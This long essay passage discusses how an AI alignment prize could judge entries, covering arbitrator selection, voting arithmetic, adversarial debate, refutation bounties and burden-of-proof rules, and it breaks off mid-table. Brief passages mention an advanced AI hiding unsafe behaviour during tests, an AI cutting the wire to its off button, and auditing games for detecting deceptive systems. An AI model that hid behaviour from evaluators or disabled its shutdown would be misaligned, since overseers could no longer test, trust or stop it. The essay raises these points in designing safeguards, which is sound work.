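Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, ran an experiment on professional arbitrators. Each participant read a short description of an imaginary case and learned, at random, either that one of the parties had appointed them or that their appointment was blind, meaning they did not know who had chosen them. They then said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's summary of the experiment, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, reports 266 participants. Those appointed by a party were roughly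 20 percentage points more likely than those with blind appointments to make the other party pay the costs.

Selection cannot explain this difference, because the experiment assigned appointments at random. The participants also had no real client to please. But the experiment measured individual answers about an imaginary case, so it cannot show how often a three-member tribunal would reach a different result. The question also concerned costs, where arbitrators have wide discretion, and the effect might be smaller on a question with a clear legal answer. An alignment judge deciding how far a result extrapolates has at least as much discretion as an arbitrator dividing costs.

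Real awards are harder to interpret. Rogers discusses a study of disputes between investors and states, which found that nearly all dissenting opinions by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the party that had appointed them. A similar study by Puig found that 65% did and that none went against the appointing party. Rogers objects that both studies counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result. Tribunals in the two samples were also unanimous in about 78% and 84% of cases, so the losing side's appointee usually signed the decision against that side. This is good evidence that appointees don't always side with the party that appointed them, but weaker evidence that they are impartial, because arbitrators may sign to stay on good terms with colleagues. Rogers herself worries about tribunals that value consensus too much.

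Her defence of party appointment starts from that worry. She accepts that these arbitrators lean towards one side, but argues that this makes them useful, because each can act as devil's advocate and challenge an agreement the others have reached too easily. An alignment panel would benefit in the same way from a judge from a sceptical camp, who will raise objections that the other judges have stopped thinking about.

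If each judge named by a camp always votes with that camp, the chair decides every disputed entry alone, and a panel of three is no more accurate than one person. The camps would then fight over who becomes chair.

Blind appointment reduces the affiliation effect by hiding who chose the judge. It does not address selection, because each side still chooses someone sympathetic. A reader of the summary also doubted that judges would stay unaware of who appointed them, since an arbitrator can often work this out from the facts of the case. This would be even easier for alignment judges. For example, someone who has spent ten years arguing that current training methods cannot work would know which side had chosen them.

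### Striking and ranking names from a common list

The two sides can start from the same list and remove the people they distrust, instead of each naming a judge. In a common version, the list has five names, and each side privately strikes two and ranks the other three. At least one name remains, and the remaining person with the best combined rank becomes the judge. A lottery breaks any tie.

If both sides answer honestly, the chosen judge is never below the middle of either side's ranking, and no one else on the list would have suited both sides better. But *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) shows that the sides often have a reason to answer dishonestly.

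Suppose one camp ranks five candidates A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them B, A, C, D, E. If both are honest, they strike D and E, and a lottery decides between A and B. But if the first camp strikes B instead of D, A wins outright. The second camp has the same reason to strike A. If both do this, C is chosen, although both camps preferred A and B.

De Clippel and colleagues prove that no procedure in which both sides answer at the same time can guarantee both good properties when the sides act strategically. They propose shortlisting instead. One side picks three of the five names, and the other side chooses the judge from those three. The side that goes first does best by listing its own favourite among the other side's top three, along with the other side's bottom two. In the example, the first camp would list A, D and E, and the second would choose A. Going first can be an advantage,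 so the sides toss a coin for it.

They tested both procedures on 158 students at New York University. Each pair of students chose among five options instead of candidates. The options were worth between nothing and $1, and the two players valued them differently. Each student played forty rounds with changing partners, ten for each of four patterns of preferences. A result counts as bad in the table below if both players would have preferred another option or if one player got an option they ranked fourth or fifth.

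| How the two players' preferences compared | Honest answers when striking and ranking | Bad results when striking and ranking | Bad results when shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Opposed only on which of two options was best | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| Opposed on best and third best, with the same second choice | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| Partly opposed, with no obvious compromise | 26% | 21% | 10% |

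Shortlisting did better in every row, although the difference in the third row could easily be due to chance. In that row, the player who went first could leave the compromise off the shortlist, and some partners retaliated by choosing an option worse for both of them.

Practice did not fix the problems with striking and ranking. When students reached the pattern in the last row early in the session, 19% of results were below the middle of someone's ranking, compared with 24% when they reached it late. With shortlisting, the rate fell from 16% to 6%.

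The gain in money was small, at most about five cents for a pair earning roughly $1.67 between them. The students also knew exactly what each option was worth to their partner, while two camps would have to guess how a candidate would vote and what the other camp thought of that candidate. Most importantly, the experiment measured only how well the choice suited the two sides, and an arbitrator or alignment judge who suits both may still rule wrongly. Shortlisting would be a sensible way for two camps to choose a chair, but the sponsor would need to check every candidate's competence before making the list.

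Striking names also works badly if one side knows more about the candidates. In American disputes between investors and their brokers, both parties receive a randomly generated list of arbitrators and strike some of them. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019 and found that arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were 50% more likely to be chosen from the list than those who tended to favour consumers. The firms had learned whom to strike. If consumers had known the candidates equally well, the two sides would have struck each other's favourites and neither type of arbitrator would have had an advantage. The firms' advantage shrank when the consumer hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

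An arbitrator one standard deviation more favourable to the industry awarded consumers 14 percentage points less of what they had claimed, or about $33,600 less in a typical case.

Arbitrators are paid only when they are selected, so they also have a reason to avoid being struck by the better-informed side. Egan and colleagues built a model of this and fitted it to the data. In the model, the whole pool of arbitrators shifts towards the industry, including people who would be impartial if they weren't competing for work. Choosing arbitrators without input from the parties would raise the average award by about $60,000. The firms' better use of strikes accounts for about 60% of that difference, and the shift in the pool accounts for the rest. Doubling arbitrators' pay would worsen this shift, because they would compete harder for the firms' approval. These figures depend on the model's assumptions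 about what motivates arbitrators, but the finding about who gets chosen comes directly from the lists.

A developer that enters an alignment prize could be in the same position as the brokerage firm. It has the staff to read everything each candidate has written, and perhaps employees who used to work with them, while an independent researcher may recognise only half the names. If the sponsor lets entrants strike judges, it should give all of them the same file on every candidate. Even then, strikes may leave the candidates who have said least about alignment, because those who have published clear opinions give both camps more reasons to strike them.

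### Drawing lots

The sponsor can also draw judges at random from a qualified pool, so that neither it nor the camps can steer the choice. A fair draw gives every party the same chance of a favourable panel, but the resulting panel may still be lopsided. The World Trade Organization assigned members of its appeals body to cases at random, and Arias (2023) found that the composition of the panel still had consequences.

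The invented pool from the discussion of conflict rules had 18 candidates once co-authors could return. Ten expected to need a new science and eight did not. There are 8,568 ways to draw five judges from 18 people. In 308 of them, all five judges come from one camp, and in another 2,380, four of the five do. A random draw would therefore put at least four judges from the same camp on the panel about 31% of the time.

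A sponsor can avoid this by drawing separately from each camp, though it then has to define the camps again. It could also let each camp strike a few names before the draw. This would remove people whom one camp cannot accept, but would not let either camp choose the winner. Nobody has tested this combination on a prize.

### Majority, supermajority and unanimity

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now called the jury theorem. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges err independently, then a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. Suppose each judge is right about an entry 80% of the time. A majority of five is right when five, four or three of them are:

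0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.942

The panel is right about 94% of the time, but whether that is good enough to award a large prize depends on how many entries are sound. Suppose 1 in 500 is. Among 5,000 entries, 10 are sound and 4,990 are not. The panel approves 94.2% of the sound entries, or 9.4 on average, and wrongly approves 5.8% of the others, or 289. Only 9.4 of its 298 awards, about 3%, go to sound entries. For the same reason, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, most positive results are false alarms.

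A stricter voting rule reduces false alarms but misses more sound entries. If an award needs all five votes, a sound entry wins with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, and an unsound one with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. The table gives average results for 5,000 entries, including two cases in which the judges do not err independently.

| Who must approve | Sound entries that win (of 10) | Unsound entries that win (of 4,990) | Share of awards that are sound |
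|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, or five who share every error | 8.0 | 998 | 0.8% |
| Two camps, each voting as a bloc | 6.4 | 200 | 3.1% |
| Any three of five independent judges | 9.4 | 289 | 3.2% |
| Any four of five independent judges | 7.4 | 34 | 18% |
| All five independent judges | 3.3 | 1.6 | 67% |

Of these rules, only unanimity makes an award more likely to be right than wrong, but it misses two sound entries in three. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each mistake is. By the earlier formula, a unanimous award from five judges, which is 67% likely to be right, is worth making if a false award is at most about twice as harmful as a missed solution. If a false award is 99 times as harmful, five judges are not enough. Eight would be enough, because their unanimous award is 99.2% likely to be right, but they would approve only one sound entry in six.

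The vote count is more informative than the fact that an entry won. A judge who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to approve a sound entry as an unsound one, so each yes multiplies the odds that the entry is sound by 4, and each no divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 499. A 3–2 vote raises them to 4 to 499, the same as a single yes, or a probability of 0.8%. After a 4–1 vote the probability is about 11%, and after 5–0 it is 67%. A sponsor that announces only that the panel approved an entry hides most of what the panel found out, so it should publish the count. Anyone who relies on the award should treat a narrow majority as very weak evidence.

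The sponsor could keep majority voting and enlarge the panel, but it would need at least 19 independent judges for an award to be more likely right than wrong. Alignment, like most fields, probably couldn't supply 19 experts whose errors are independent.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

If all five judges belong to one camp and share all its errors, they vote the same way on every entry. Their 5–0 votes look as convincing as those of independent judges, but the panel is right only 80% of the time, and under 1% of its awards go to sound entries. Requiring unanimity would not change the results, because every vote is already unanimous.

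Adding a second camp helps if it makes different errors. Suppose each camp votes as a bloc, is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the other, and both must approve. A sound entry wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and an unsound one with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. That leaves 6.4 sound winners and about 200 unsound ones. The share of winners that are sound rises from 0.8% with one camp to 3.1%, about the same as for a majority of five independent judges.

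Real judges from the same camp share some errors but not others. On the panel with three judges from each camp, suppose an award needs at least two votes from each camp. If the judges within a camp always agree, this is the case just described, and 3% of awards are sound. If all six judges err independently, at least two of a camp's three judges are right 89.6% of the time, and 13% of awards are sound. A real panel would fall somewhere between these figures, so recruiting judges who differ within each camp is worth nearly as much effort as balancing the camps.

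Judges can also lose their independence in discussion if they follow the panel's best-known member. Each judge should therefore record a vote and the reasons for it before they confer or hear from a developer's employees. Judges can change their votes afterwards, since one may have spotted an error that the others missed, but the sponsor will still know how many found the entry convincing on their own.

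### Requiring named opponents to agree

Some people have proposed awarding a grand prize for solving alignment only if both Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that the entry deserves it. The proposal came up in an online discussion about paying a thousand researchers to spend three months on alignment. The participant who mentioned it thought the rule was better than none, but doubted that so many researchers would see it as fair.

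The idea is attractive because these two men disagree about what would work, so an entry that satisfies both has withstood two different sets of objections.

The usual objection to requiring unanimity is that it gives each judge a veto. An entry could convince every other expert and still lose because one judge would not change his mind. The discussion gave the example of iterated distillation and amplification, a plan to build capable AI in steps by training each new model to imitate a person helped by copies of the last one. Christiano once had high hopes for it and Yudkowsky did not think it promising, and they could not settle the matter even though both knew the subject extremely well. Entrants who expect a similar deadlock have little reason to enter.

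A defender of the rule can reply that the veto is its purpose. When a false award would do much more harm than a missed solution, an objection from a well-informed critic is a good reason to wait. How well the veto protects against false awards depends on the judge who holds it.

Two opponents who are each right 80% of the time are no better than two blocs, and 97% of their joint awards would be false. The result improves if one of them is far stricter, approving only half of all sound entries but just one unsound entry in a thousand. He and an ordinary judge, who is right 80% of the time, would both approve 4 of the 10 sound entries (10 × 0.5 × 0.8) and about 1 of the 4,990 unsound ones (4,990 × 0.001 × 0.2). Four in five of their awards would be sound, a higher share than if five ordinary judges had to agree unanimously.

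A sponsor would find it hard to tell a severe judge from one who rejects everything, and the second judge's veto would only ensure that the sponsor keeps its money. The sponsor can measure how often a severe judge approves bad entries by slipping deliberately flawed ones in among the real submissions, but it can't measure how often he approves good ones, because nobody has a solution to alignment to test him with.

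A sponsor could limit the veto by requiring whoever uses it to name a specific failure that others can check, as ARC had to do when it refused its basic prize. Or it could give each camp's veto to three judges instead of one, so that two could overrule the third. The prize would then also continue if a famous judge lost interest, fell ill or took a job at a developer.

Another participant in the discussion wanted to drop named opponents and let a majority of a chosen group decide, with no argument afterwards. Researchers could ask the judges beforehand what they would count as progress, or ask people good at predicting the judges' answers. The first participant replied that a thousand researchers who did not share the judges' assumptions would have no reason to trust them. The other suggested starting with fewer researchers, perhaps fifty influential ones. This would make it easier for judges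 and entrants to talk, but it would not answer the objection about trust.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The figure of 1 sound entry in 500 is invented, and it may be much too high for a prize that asks for a full solution. If no entry is sound, any award goes to an unsound one, whatever the voting rule. The 80% is also a guess, and it implicitly assumes that judges are as good at rejecting unsound entries as at approving sound ones, an assumption that matters more than it seems to.

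Judges may well be better at rejecting unsound entries than at recognising sound ones, since one clear failure is enough to rule out a method. Suppose each of five independent judges approves 80% of sound entries and 20% of unsound ones. Only 3.2% of the awards made by majority vote would then be sound. If each judge approved only 5% of unsound entries, the majority would approve 9.4 sound entries and about 6 unsound ones, so 62% of awards would be sound. If each judge instead approved 95% of sound entries but still approved 20% of unsound ones, the share would rise only to 3.3%. When sound entries are rare, a sponsor should look for judges who are good at finding flaws.

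The model also treats all unsound entries as equally hard to reject, but some will contain a flaw that nobody in any camp knows how to look for. For example, an entry might rest on a false belief about neural networks that all the judges share. Suppose 1% of the 4,990 unsound entries, about 50, look exactly like sound ones to every judge because of such flaws. Any voting rule is then as likely to approve one of these as it is to approve a sound entry. Even if the judges rejected every other unsound entry, these 50 would outnumber the 10 sound entries, and no more than 17% of awards could go to sound entries.

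If every judge has this blind spot, the share of sound awards under unanimity falls from 67% to about 15%. Adding judges or camps cannot raise the share above 17%, because they would have the same blind spot. Only a new kind of evidence can fix this, such as an experiment that could show the shared belief to be false.

### Screening before the vote

A sponsor can screen out most of the bad entries before the panel sees them, rather than make the vote stricter. The screen can use automatic tests, proof checks and a published list of known failures. Suppose 10 of 5,000 entries are sound, and the screen stops 98% of the unsound entries but also one sound entry by mistake. The panel then receives 9 sound entries and about 100 unsound ones, so roughly 1 entry in 12 is sound instead of 1 in 500.

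| Votes required from five independent judges | Sound awards without screening | Sound awards after screening | Sound entries that win after screening (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3.2% | 59% | 8.5 |
| Four | 18% | 91% | 6.6 |
| Five | 67% | 99% | 2.9 |

Screening followed by a four-to-one rule is better than unanimity alone because a larger share of the awards go to sound entries, and twice as many sound entries receive awards. The judges also have to read only 109 of the 5,000 entries.

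These numbers hold only if the screen catches different errors than the panel does. Screeners who were trained by the judges may let through the same entries that would fool the judges, and the panel's approval would then add much less than the table suggests. A screen that runs experiments is less likely to have this problem than one that reads essays. A second panel can provide similar protection if it can cancel awards, which the Future Fund's superforecasters could not do.

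Under a unanimity rule, a good screen can lead judges to approve entries they doubt. Suppose a judge finds a screened entry unconvincing. Her vote matters only if the other four have all voted yes, so she may reason as if they had. Four yes votes multiply the screened odds of 9 to 100 by 256, and her own doubt divides them by 4, leaving a probability of about 85% that the entry is sound. She could sensibly conclude that her doubt is a mistake and vote yes. If all five judges reason this way, each relies on votes that the others cast for the same reason, and unanimity no longer protects against unsound entries. The sponsor should therefore tell judges to vote on their own reading of the entry and let the voting rule combine their opinions.

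## Judging by attack and debate

Judges who vote on their own reading of an entry have to think of the objections themselves. In adversarial judging, people with an interest in the result argue the case. One side attacks the claim, the other defends it, and the judge decides based on what they present. The judge needs to know less about the subject, because it is usually easier to follow an argument that a method fails than to discover one. Criminal trials work this way, and nobody expects a defence lawyer to be impartial or to volunteer information that would hurt the client.

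### Why a sponsor might hire partisans

The best-known economic argument for this arrangement is in Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). In their model, a decision-maker pays other people to look for evidence for and against a proposal. Evidence is hard to describe in a contract before anyone has found it, so their pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a sponsor can accept an alignment claim, reject it or leave it open. A search for evidence on either side takes $6,000 worth of work and succeeds 60% of the time. The sponsor accepts or rejects the claim if all the evidence points one way, and leaves it open if there is evidence on both sides or none.

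Now suppose the sponsor hires one investigator and pays a bonus for any firm decision. If the investigator searches in only one direction, they have a 60% chance of earning the bonus. If they search in both, they earn it only when one search succeeds and the other fails, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The second search costs another $6,000 and makes the bonus less likely, so no bonus is large enough to make it worthwhile.

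The sponsor can instead hire two advocates, paying one $25,000 if the paper is accepted and the other the same amount if it is rejected. Each wins 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time, so each expects to earn $6,000, exactly the cost of the search. If searches succeeded only 40% of the time, a single investigator could be persuaded to do both with a $75,000 bonus, but the sponsor would then expect to pay $36,000 for work that two advocates would do for $12,000.

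*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model's assumption that advocates cannot forge or conceal evidence, but real advocates can conceal it. If a critic finds a result that supports the entrant and keeps quiet, the sponsor may leave open a claim that it should have accepted. The argument for two advocates also weakens if the sponsor can pay for evidence directly. In the example, a single investigator paid $10,000 per piece of evidence would search in both directions. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, lets pay depend on the information provided and still finds that partisans cost less than impartial investigators.

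Beniers and colleagues add that the two sides should often take turns. If both search at once and the defence finds something early, the critic can only restore doubt, which earns nothing. To keep the critic searching, the sponsor would have to pay for undecided outcomes as well, and some of that money would go to people who had not searched. If the defence goes first, the sponsor can set the critic's reward after seeing the defence's evidence. Taking turns takes longer, or leaves each side less time to search. A prize sponsor has a simpler reason to let the entrant go first. The sponsor will refuse the award unless someone makes a case for the entry, so it need not pay for attacks on entries that lack one.

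Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. In his model, hearing the parties is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. The advantage comes from what the arbitrator can learn when neither side proves its case. An earlier version of the paper, Shin (1996), attributes it to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information.

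Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) reach a contrary result in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. They assume that the parties know more but an ideal investigator is neutral. A judge in an adversarial hearing compares the most favourable evidence each side could find, while the neutral investigator averages a sample. They find that neither procedure is always better. For an alignment claim, though, the average is often the wrong measure. As Navaie argues, a score of 99.9% on a safety test is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, and a hostile critic will go straight to those cases.

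### Builders and breakers

One participant in an online discussion of alignment prizes proposed a tournament for judging Friendly AI designs. Its role names come from ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

1. People sign up as builders, breakers or judges.
2. In each round, the organisers form groups with one person in each role.
3. The builder proposes a way to build Friendly AI and the breaker tries to show that it would not work, while the judge moderates.
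4. Each judge watches several of these exchanges, then ranks the builders and, separately, the breakers.
5. The organisers combine the rankings from different judges, and the highest-scoring builders and breakers go through to the next round.
6. The best builders and the best breakers at the end win prizes.

Builders therefore compete with other builders, and breakers with other breakers. The proposer preferred anonymous written exchanges. Anonymity would help judges stay impartial and make losing less embarrassing, although a well-known researcher's ideas may be easy to recognise. Later contestants could also learn from the texts of earlier rounds. If most proposals had no good answer to a problem, breakers would all start to raise it, and a builder who could solve it would have an excellent chance of winning.

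The draw can be unfair. Suppose builder A's plan has two flaws and builder B's has four. If A draws a strong breaker who finds both flaws and B draws a weaker breaker who finds only one, B's plan looks better. The proposer later suggested having one judge watch all four pairings of two builders with two breakers. The strong breaker would then find two flaws in A's plan and four in B's. This doubles the number of exchanges the judge has to follow for each pair of plans.

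For the same reason, attacks that worked on one entry are a poor test of the next, so breakers need to design new ones for each entry. For example, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures whether language models give true answers, contains a disproportionate number that GPT-3 got wrong. A different model that is just as prone to false answers should therefore score better.

The proposer wanted leading alignment researchers as judges, at least in the later rounds, to give the prizes more legitimacy. If too few researchers were available, contestants could judge matches they were not playing in. But contestants could improve their own chances by marking down strong competitors, so the proposer came to prefer paying judges in cash.

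Nobody seems to have run this tournament for a large prize. As designed, it would be better at producing criticism than at deciding whether anyone has solved alignment. Judges rank the entries against each other, so somebody wins even if every plan fails. They also rank the breakers, who can rank highly with a persuasive but false objection. A sponsor could use the tournament to choose finalists and leave the award to a panel that can reject all of them.

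### Paying for refutations

A refutation bounty is a payment to anyone who shows that a claimed solution fails. It pays for evidence directly, which Dewatripont and Tirole assumed to be impossible, and it can attract people the organisers wouldn't have thought to invite. A sponsor about to spend $100 million on a method that doesn't work should be willing to pay $10 million to learn that it doesn't.

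The sponsor has to say beforehand what counts as a refutation. ARC's demand for a concrete counterexample is a good starting point. For an experimental claim, the bounty could go to anyone who makes the trained model misbehave within stated limits on access and computing power, as long as a second team can reproduce the result.

The bounty for a fatal flaw should rise as attacks on an entry fail. Suppose a search costs a critic $20,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a fatal flaw if there is one. When 499 entries in 500 are unsound, a bounty of about $40,000 covers the cost. Once repeated failures have reduced the chance of a flaw to 10%, the bounty has to be $400,000. If it were fixed, critics would attack hopeless entries and stop when an entry began to look good, which is when the sponsor most needs them. Alternatively, the sponsor could pay critics a fee for a documented search, whatever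 they find. It would then have to check that they had searched, for example by giving them some entries with flaws it had planted.

An entrant could also exploit a bounty by submitting a method with a hidden flaw and telling a friend where to find it. The sponsor can reduce this risk by opening bounties only on finalists and refusing claims from people with ties to the entrant. Making entrants pay for the bounty would also discourage weak entries, but it would exclude researchers who can't afford it.

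### Rival teams and a new cipher

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designs for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), to replace one whose keys had become too short. It accepted fifteen designs in 1998, published them and asked everyone to attack them. Some of the best attackers were the designers of rival ciphers, who had the skill and a reason to use it. Several of them broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it.

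NIST was the judge because it sets such standards for the US government, and it had no entry of its own. It chose five finalists in 1999. At the last public conference, in April 2000, it asked attendees for their opinions. Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, received 86 votes in favour and 10 against, while IBM's design received 13 in favour and 84 against. NIST chose Rijndael that October and made it the official standard in 2001. The losing teams largely accepted the decision, and Bruce Schneier, whose team had designed another finalist, publicly praised the process. The decision was surely easier to accept because an American agency had passed over several American entries.

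The attacks eliminated weak ciphers but did not determine the winner. NIST concluded that all five finalists were secure enough, and then gave considerable weight to speed and ease of use on different devices. A cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, so cryptographers can measure how close an attack has come by counting the rounds it breaks. Published attacks had reached seven of Rijndael's ten rounds in the version with the shortest keys, but at most nine of the 32 rounds in Serpent, another finalist. NIST chose Rijndael despite its smaller security margin because it thought that margin was adequate.

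Judges of alignment claims have no such scale. Cryptographers also agree on what it means to break a cipher, roughly that someone can recover a key with less work than trying every possible one. A breaker in an alignment contest might show that an AI would cut the wire to its off button during an unrelated task. Koen Holtman could reply that his definition of corrigibility never required the AI to protect the wire. The judge would have to choose a definition before deciding whether the attack had succeeded.

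### A wager on the origin of COVID-19

In 2024 two judges decided a debate about whether the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory or passed to people from animals. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, Saar Wilf, a wealthy Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim to answer disputed questions by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, staked a large part of his savings on the COVID-19 bet and defended an animal origin.

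They advertised for judges on an online forum and agreed on two. One was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and the other was an applied mathematician who had worked on models of viruses. The contestants paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, in which each side spoke for an hour and a half and then both answered questions for three hours. In one session, Wilf let a specialist argue in his place.

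Miller would lose his money only if both judges found against him. He put the chance at 20% for each judge, so 4% for both if their decisions were independent. The 4% was probably too low, because both judges watched the same debate. If he had performed badly, as he feared, he might have lost both votes.

Both judges found for Miller. Wilf disputed the result in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024). He wrote that his side had tried to state the opposing case fairly and had therefore avoided extreme probabilities, while Miller had not. He said that when the judges couldn't tell who was right, they settled on some average of the two sides' numbers, which favoured whoever had exaggerated more.

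The arithmetic behind this complaint is sound, whether or not the judges did what he alleges. Suppose one side claims that a piece of evidence makes its theory 10 times more likely, and the other claims that it makes the opposite theory 10,000 times more likely. A judge who takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale favours the second side by √(10,000/10), or about 32 to 1, without learning anything about the evidence. Miller later said that his most extreme odds were a joke, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*. Judges should ask each side to justify its numbers, and give no weight to those it cannot defend.

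The verdict persuaded some spectators more than it did the loser. One spectator lowered his estimate of the chance of a laboratory leak from about 70% to between 1% and 5%, although he had watched only the opening arguments and parts of the rest. Nobody can check the judges' verdict against a known answer. An advisory group to the World Health Organization has since called an animal origin the best supported explanation, but said the question is not conclusively settled.

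Wilf had agreed to the judges and put up his stake, so his objections could not stop the payment. When he accepted a similar offer from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy anti-vaccine campaigner, the two sides spent a year without agreeing on judges.

### Predictions about consciousness

An adversarial collaboration is a joint experiment by scientists who disagree. They agree beforehand on what each theory predicts and how they will interpret the possible results. The Cogitate Consortium published one in Nature in 2025 that tested two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect the crucial activity mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it across the brain.

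Leading supporters of both theories designed the experiment with researchers who were committed to neither. They registered the predictions in advance. The neutral researchers ran the tests, recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at images for different lengths of time. The first theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The second predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it disappeared.

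Some predictions of each theory succeeded, but the lasting synchronisation did not appear and the second burst was generally missing. The consortium concluded that the results seriously challenged both theories and did not declare a winner. Neither theory lost its leading supporters. They had agreed on the predictions, but a supporter can still blame a failed prediction on the measurement method or on an inessential part of the theory. The collaboration did not bring outsiders to agreement either. After the consortium announced its first results in 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

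Alignment judges could borrow the advance predictions. Before anyone tests a method on a larger model, the entrant and the critic would each write down which results would count against them, and how heavily. This would prevent many arguments about what the test was meant to show. Each side should also have to say whether a failed prediction would refute the whole claim, since the consciousness researchers could accept their results and still keep their theories.

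### What it means to survive an attack

One valid attack can refute an alignment claim, but a failed attack may only show that the attacker missed the flaw. Suppose 1 entry in 500 is sound, as in the voting examples, and breakers find a fatal flaw in 90% of the unsound ones. Out of 500 entries, that leaves 1 sound entry and about 50 unsound ones, so a survivor has about a 2% chance of being sound. To raise that chance to 50%, the breakers would have to catch 99.8% of the unsound entries.

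Three teams that each independently find 90% of flaws would together miss only 1 unsound entry in 1,000, and an entry that survived all three would be sound about 67% of the time. But teams with the same training will tend to miss the same flaws, as judges from one camp do. The sponsor should therefore choose attackers who work in different ways, such as one team that looks for gaps in proofs and another that studies what goes on inside the trained network.

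The sponsor can estimate how good the attackers are by having another team hide a known flaw in a model for them to find. Researchers call this an auditing game. Some have sketched a series of such challenges with bronze, silver and gold awards. Researchers might win bronze within a couple of years, while gold would require them to detect deceptive systems reliably. If the attackers succeed, the sponsor has some evidence that they could find a similar flaw in a real entry, but weaker evidence that they could find flaws that nobody yet knows how to plant.

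An advanced AI, unlike a cipher, might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, as Navaie warns, so it could pass without being safe. When a claim concerns systems that don't exist yet, critics can attack only the argument and the supporting experiments.

### When one side is stronger or stays silent

Adversarial judging works best when both sides are good at it. Miller won, although Wilf could afford to lose $100,000 far more easily. In Demougin and Deffains (2008), *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at lower social cost. It may still be the worse choice, because each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, whereas a state that runs the investigation itself can decide how much to spend.

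A developer could assign fifty engineers to defend its entry against one academic with a small grant. Suppose each team given $50,000 to attack an entry has an independent 20% chance of finding a fatal flaw. With ten such teams, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 89%. The sponsor should therefore pay for the attacks and base their budget on the importance of the claim rather than on what critics can afford. An independent researcher with a promising entry may also need a paid defender, since otherwise a skilled critic could defeat a good method that its inventor explained badly.

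Money does not help if someone chooses to keep quiet. A developer has a good reason to publish a flaw it finds in a competitor's method, unless its own products use the same method or the attack would reveal something about an unreleased model. An entrant might be able to answer an objection but prefer to keep the answer a trade secret. The AES competition had a similar weakness, because an intelligence agency that knew how to break one of the ciphers would have had a strong reason not to tell NIST.

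Opposed interests usually reduce this problem. Beniers and colleagues describe an earlier model by Milgrom and Roberts in which interested parties can hide information but not alter it. A decision-maker who doesn't think about why a party is silent is more likely to learn the truth when the parties want different things, because one of them will probably gain by revealing it. But if every developer would benefit from a reassuring verdict, their rivalry will not bring out evidence that embarrasses all of them. Critics with no ties to any developer have to look for that evidence, and they need access to the models.

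### Who has to prove what

Suppose the attacks end without revealing a fatal flaw, but neither the entrant nor the judge can prove whether the proposal will work. More debate will not help, so the sponsor needs a rule for what happens when doubt remains.

Courts have such rules because they cannot leave a case undecided. In an English case, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system in which a disputed fact either happened or did not. If the court remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses. Four rules for allocating this burden could apply to a prize.

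**The entrant must prove the claim.** This rule protects best against a false award. Taken literally, it also rules out every claim about future systems, because nobody can prove how a system that doesn't exist will behave.

**The critic must prove the claim false.** ARC's basic prize came close to this rule, which suits small awards for interesting ideas. In a prize for solving alignment, the rule would reward any entry too vague or too novel for critics to refute in the time available.

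**Each side proves what it asserts.** Under the arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, each party must prove the facts it relies on (O'Malley 2012, *Rules of Evidence in International Arbitration*). Under the same rule, an entrant who says that a method removes deception would have to show that it does, and a critic who says that the effect disappears in larger models would have to show that. This stops both sides from relying on bare assertion, but does not determine who wins if neither can support its point.

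**The burden of producing evidence shifts.** *Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration* (Duggal, 2019) describes how a party with the initial burden can pass it to the other side by providing evidence. Under this rule, an entrant would first have to make a reasonable case. Critics would then have to name a specific way the method could fail, and the entrant would have to answer it.

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, screening left 9 sound and 100 unsound entries. Suppose a reasonable case can be made for 80% of the sound entries and 20% of the unsound ones, and a team of critics can refute 90% of the unsound entries it examines and none of the sound ones. The table omits the rule that each side proves what it asserts, because that rule does not decide the doubtful cases.

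| Rule | Sound entries that win (of 9) | Unsound entries that win (of 100) | Share of awards that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant must prove the claim | 0 | 0 | No awards |
| Critic must prove it false | 9 | 10 | 47% |
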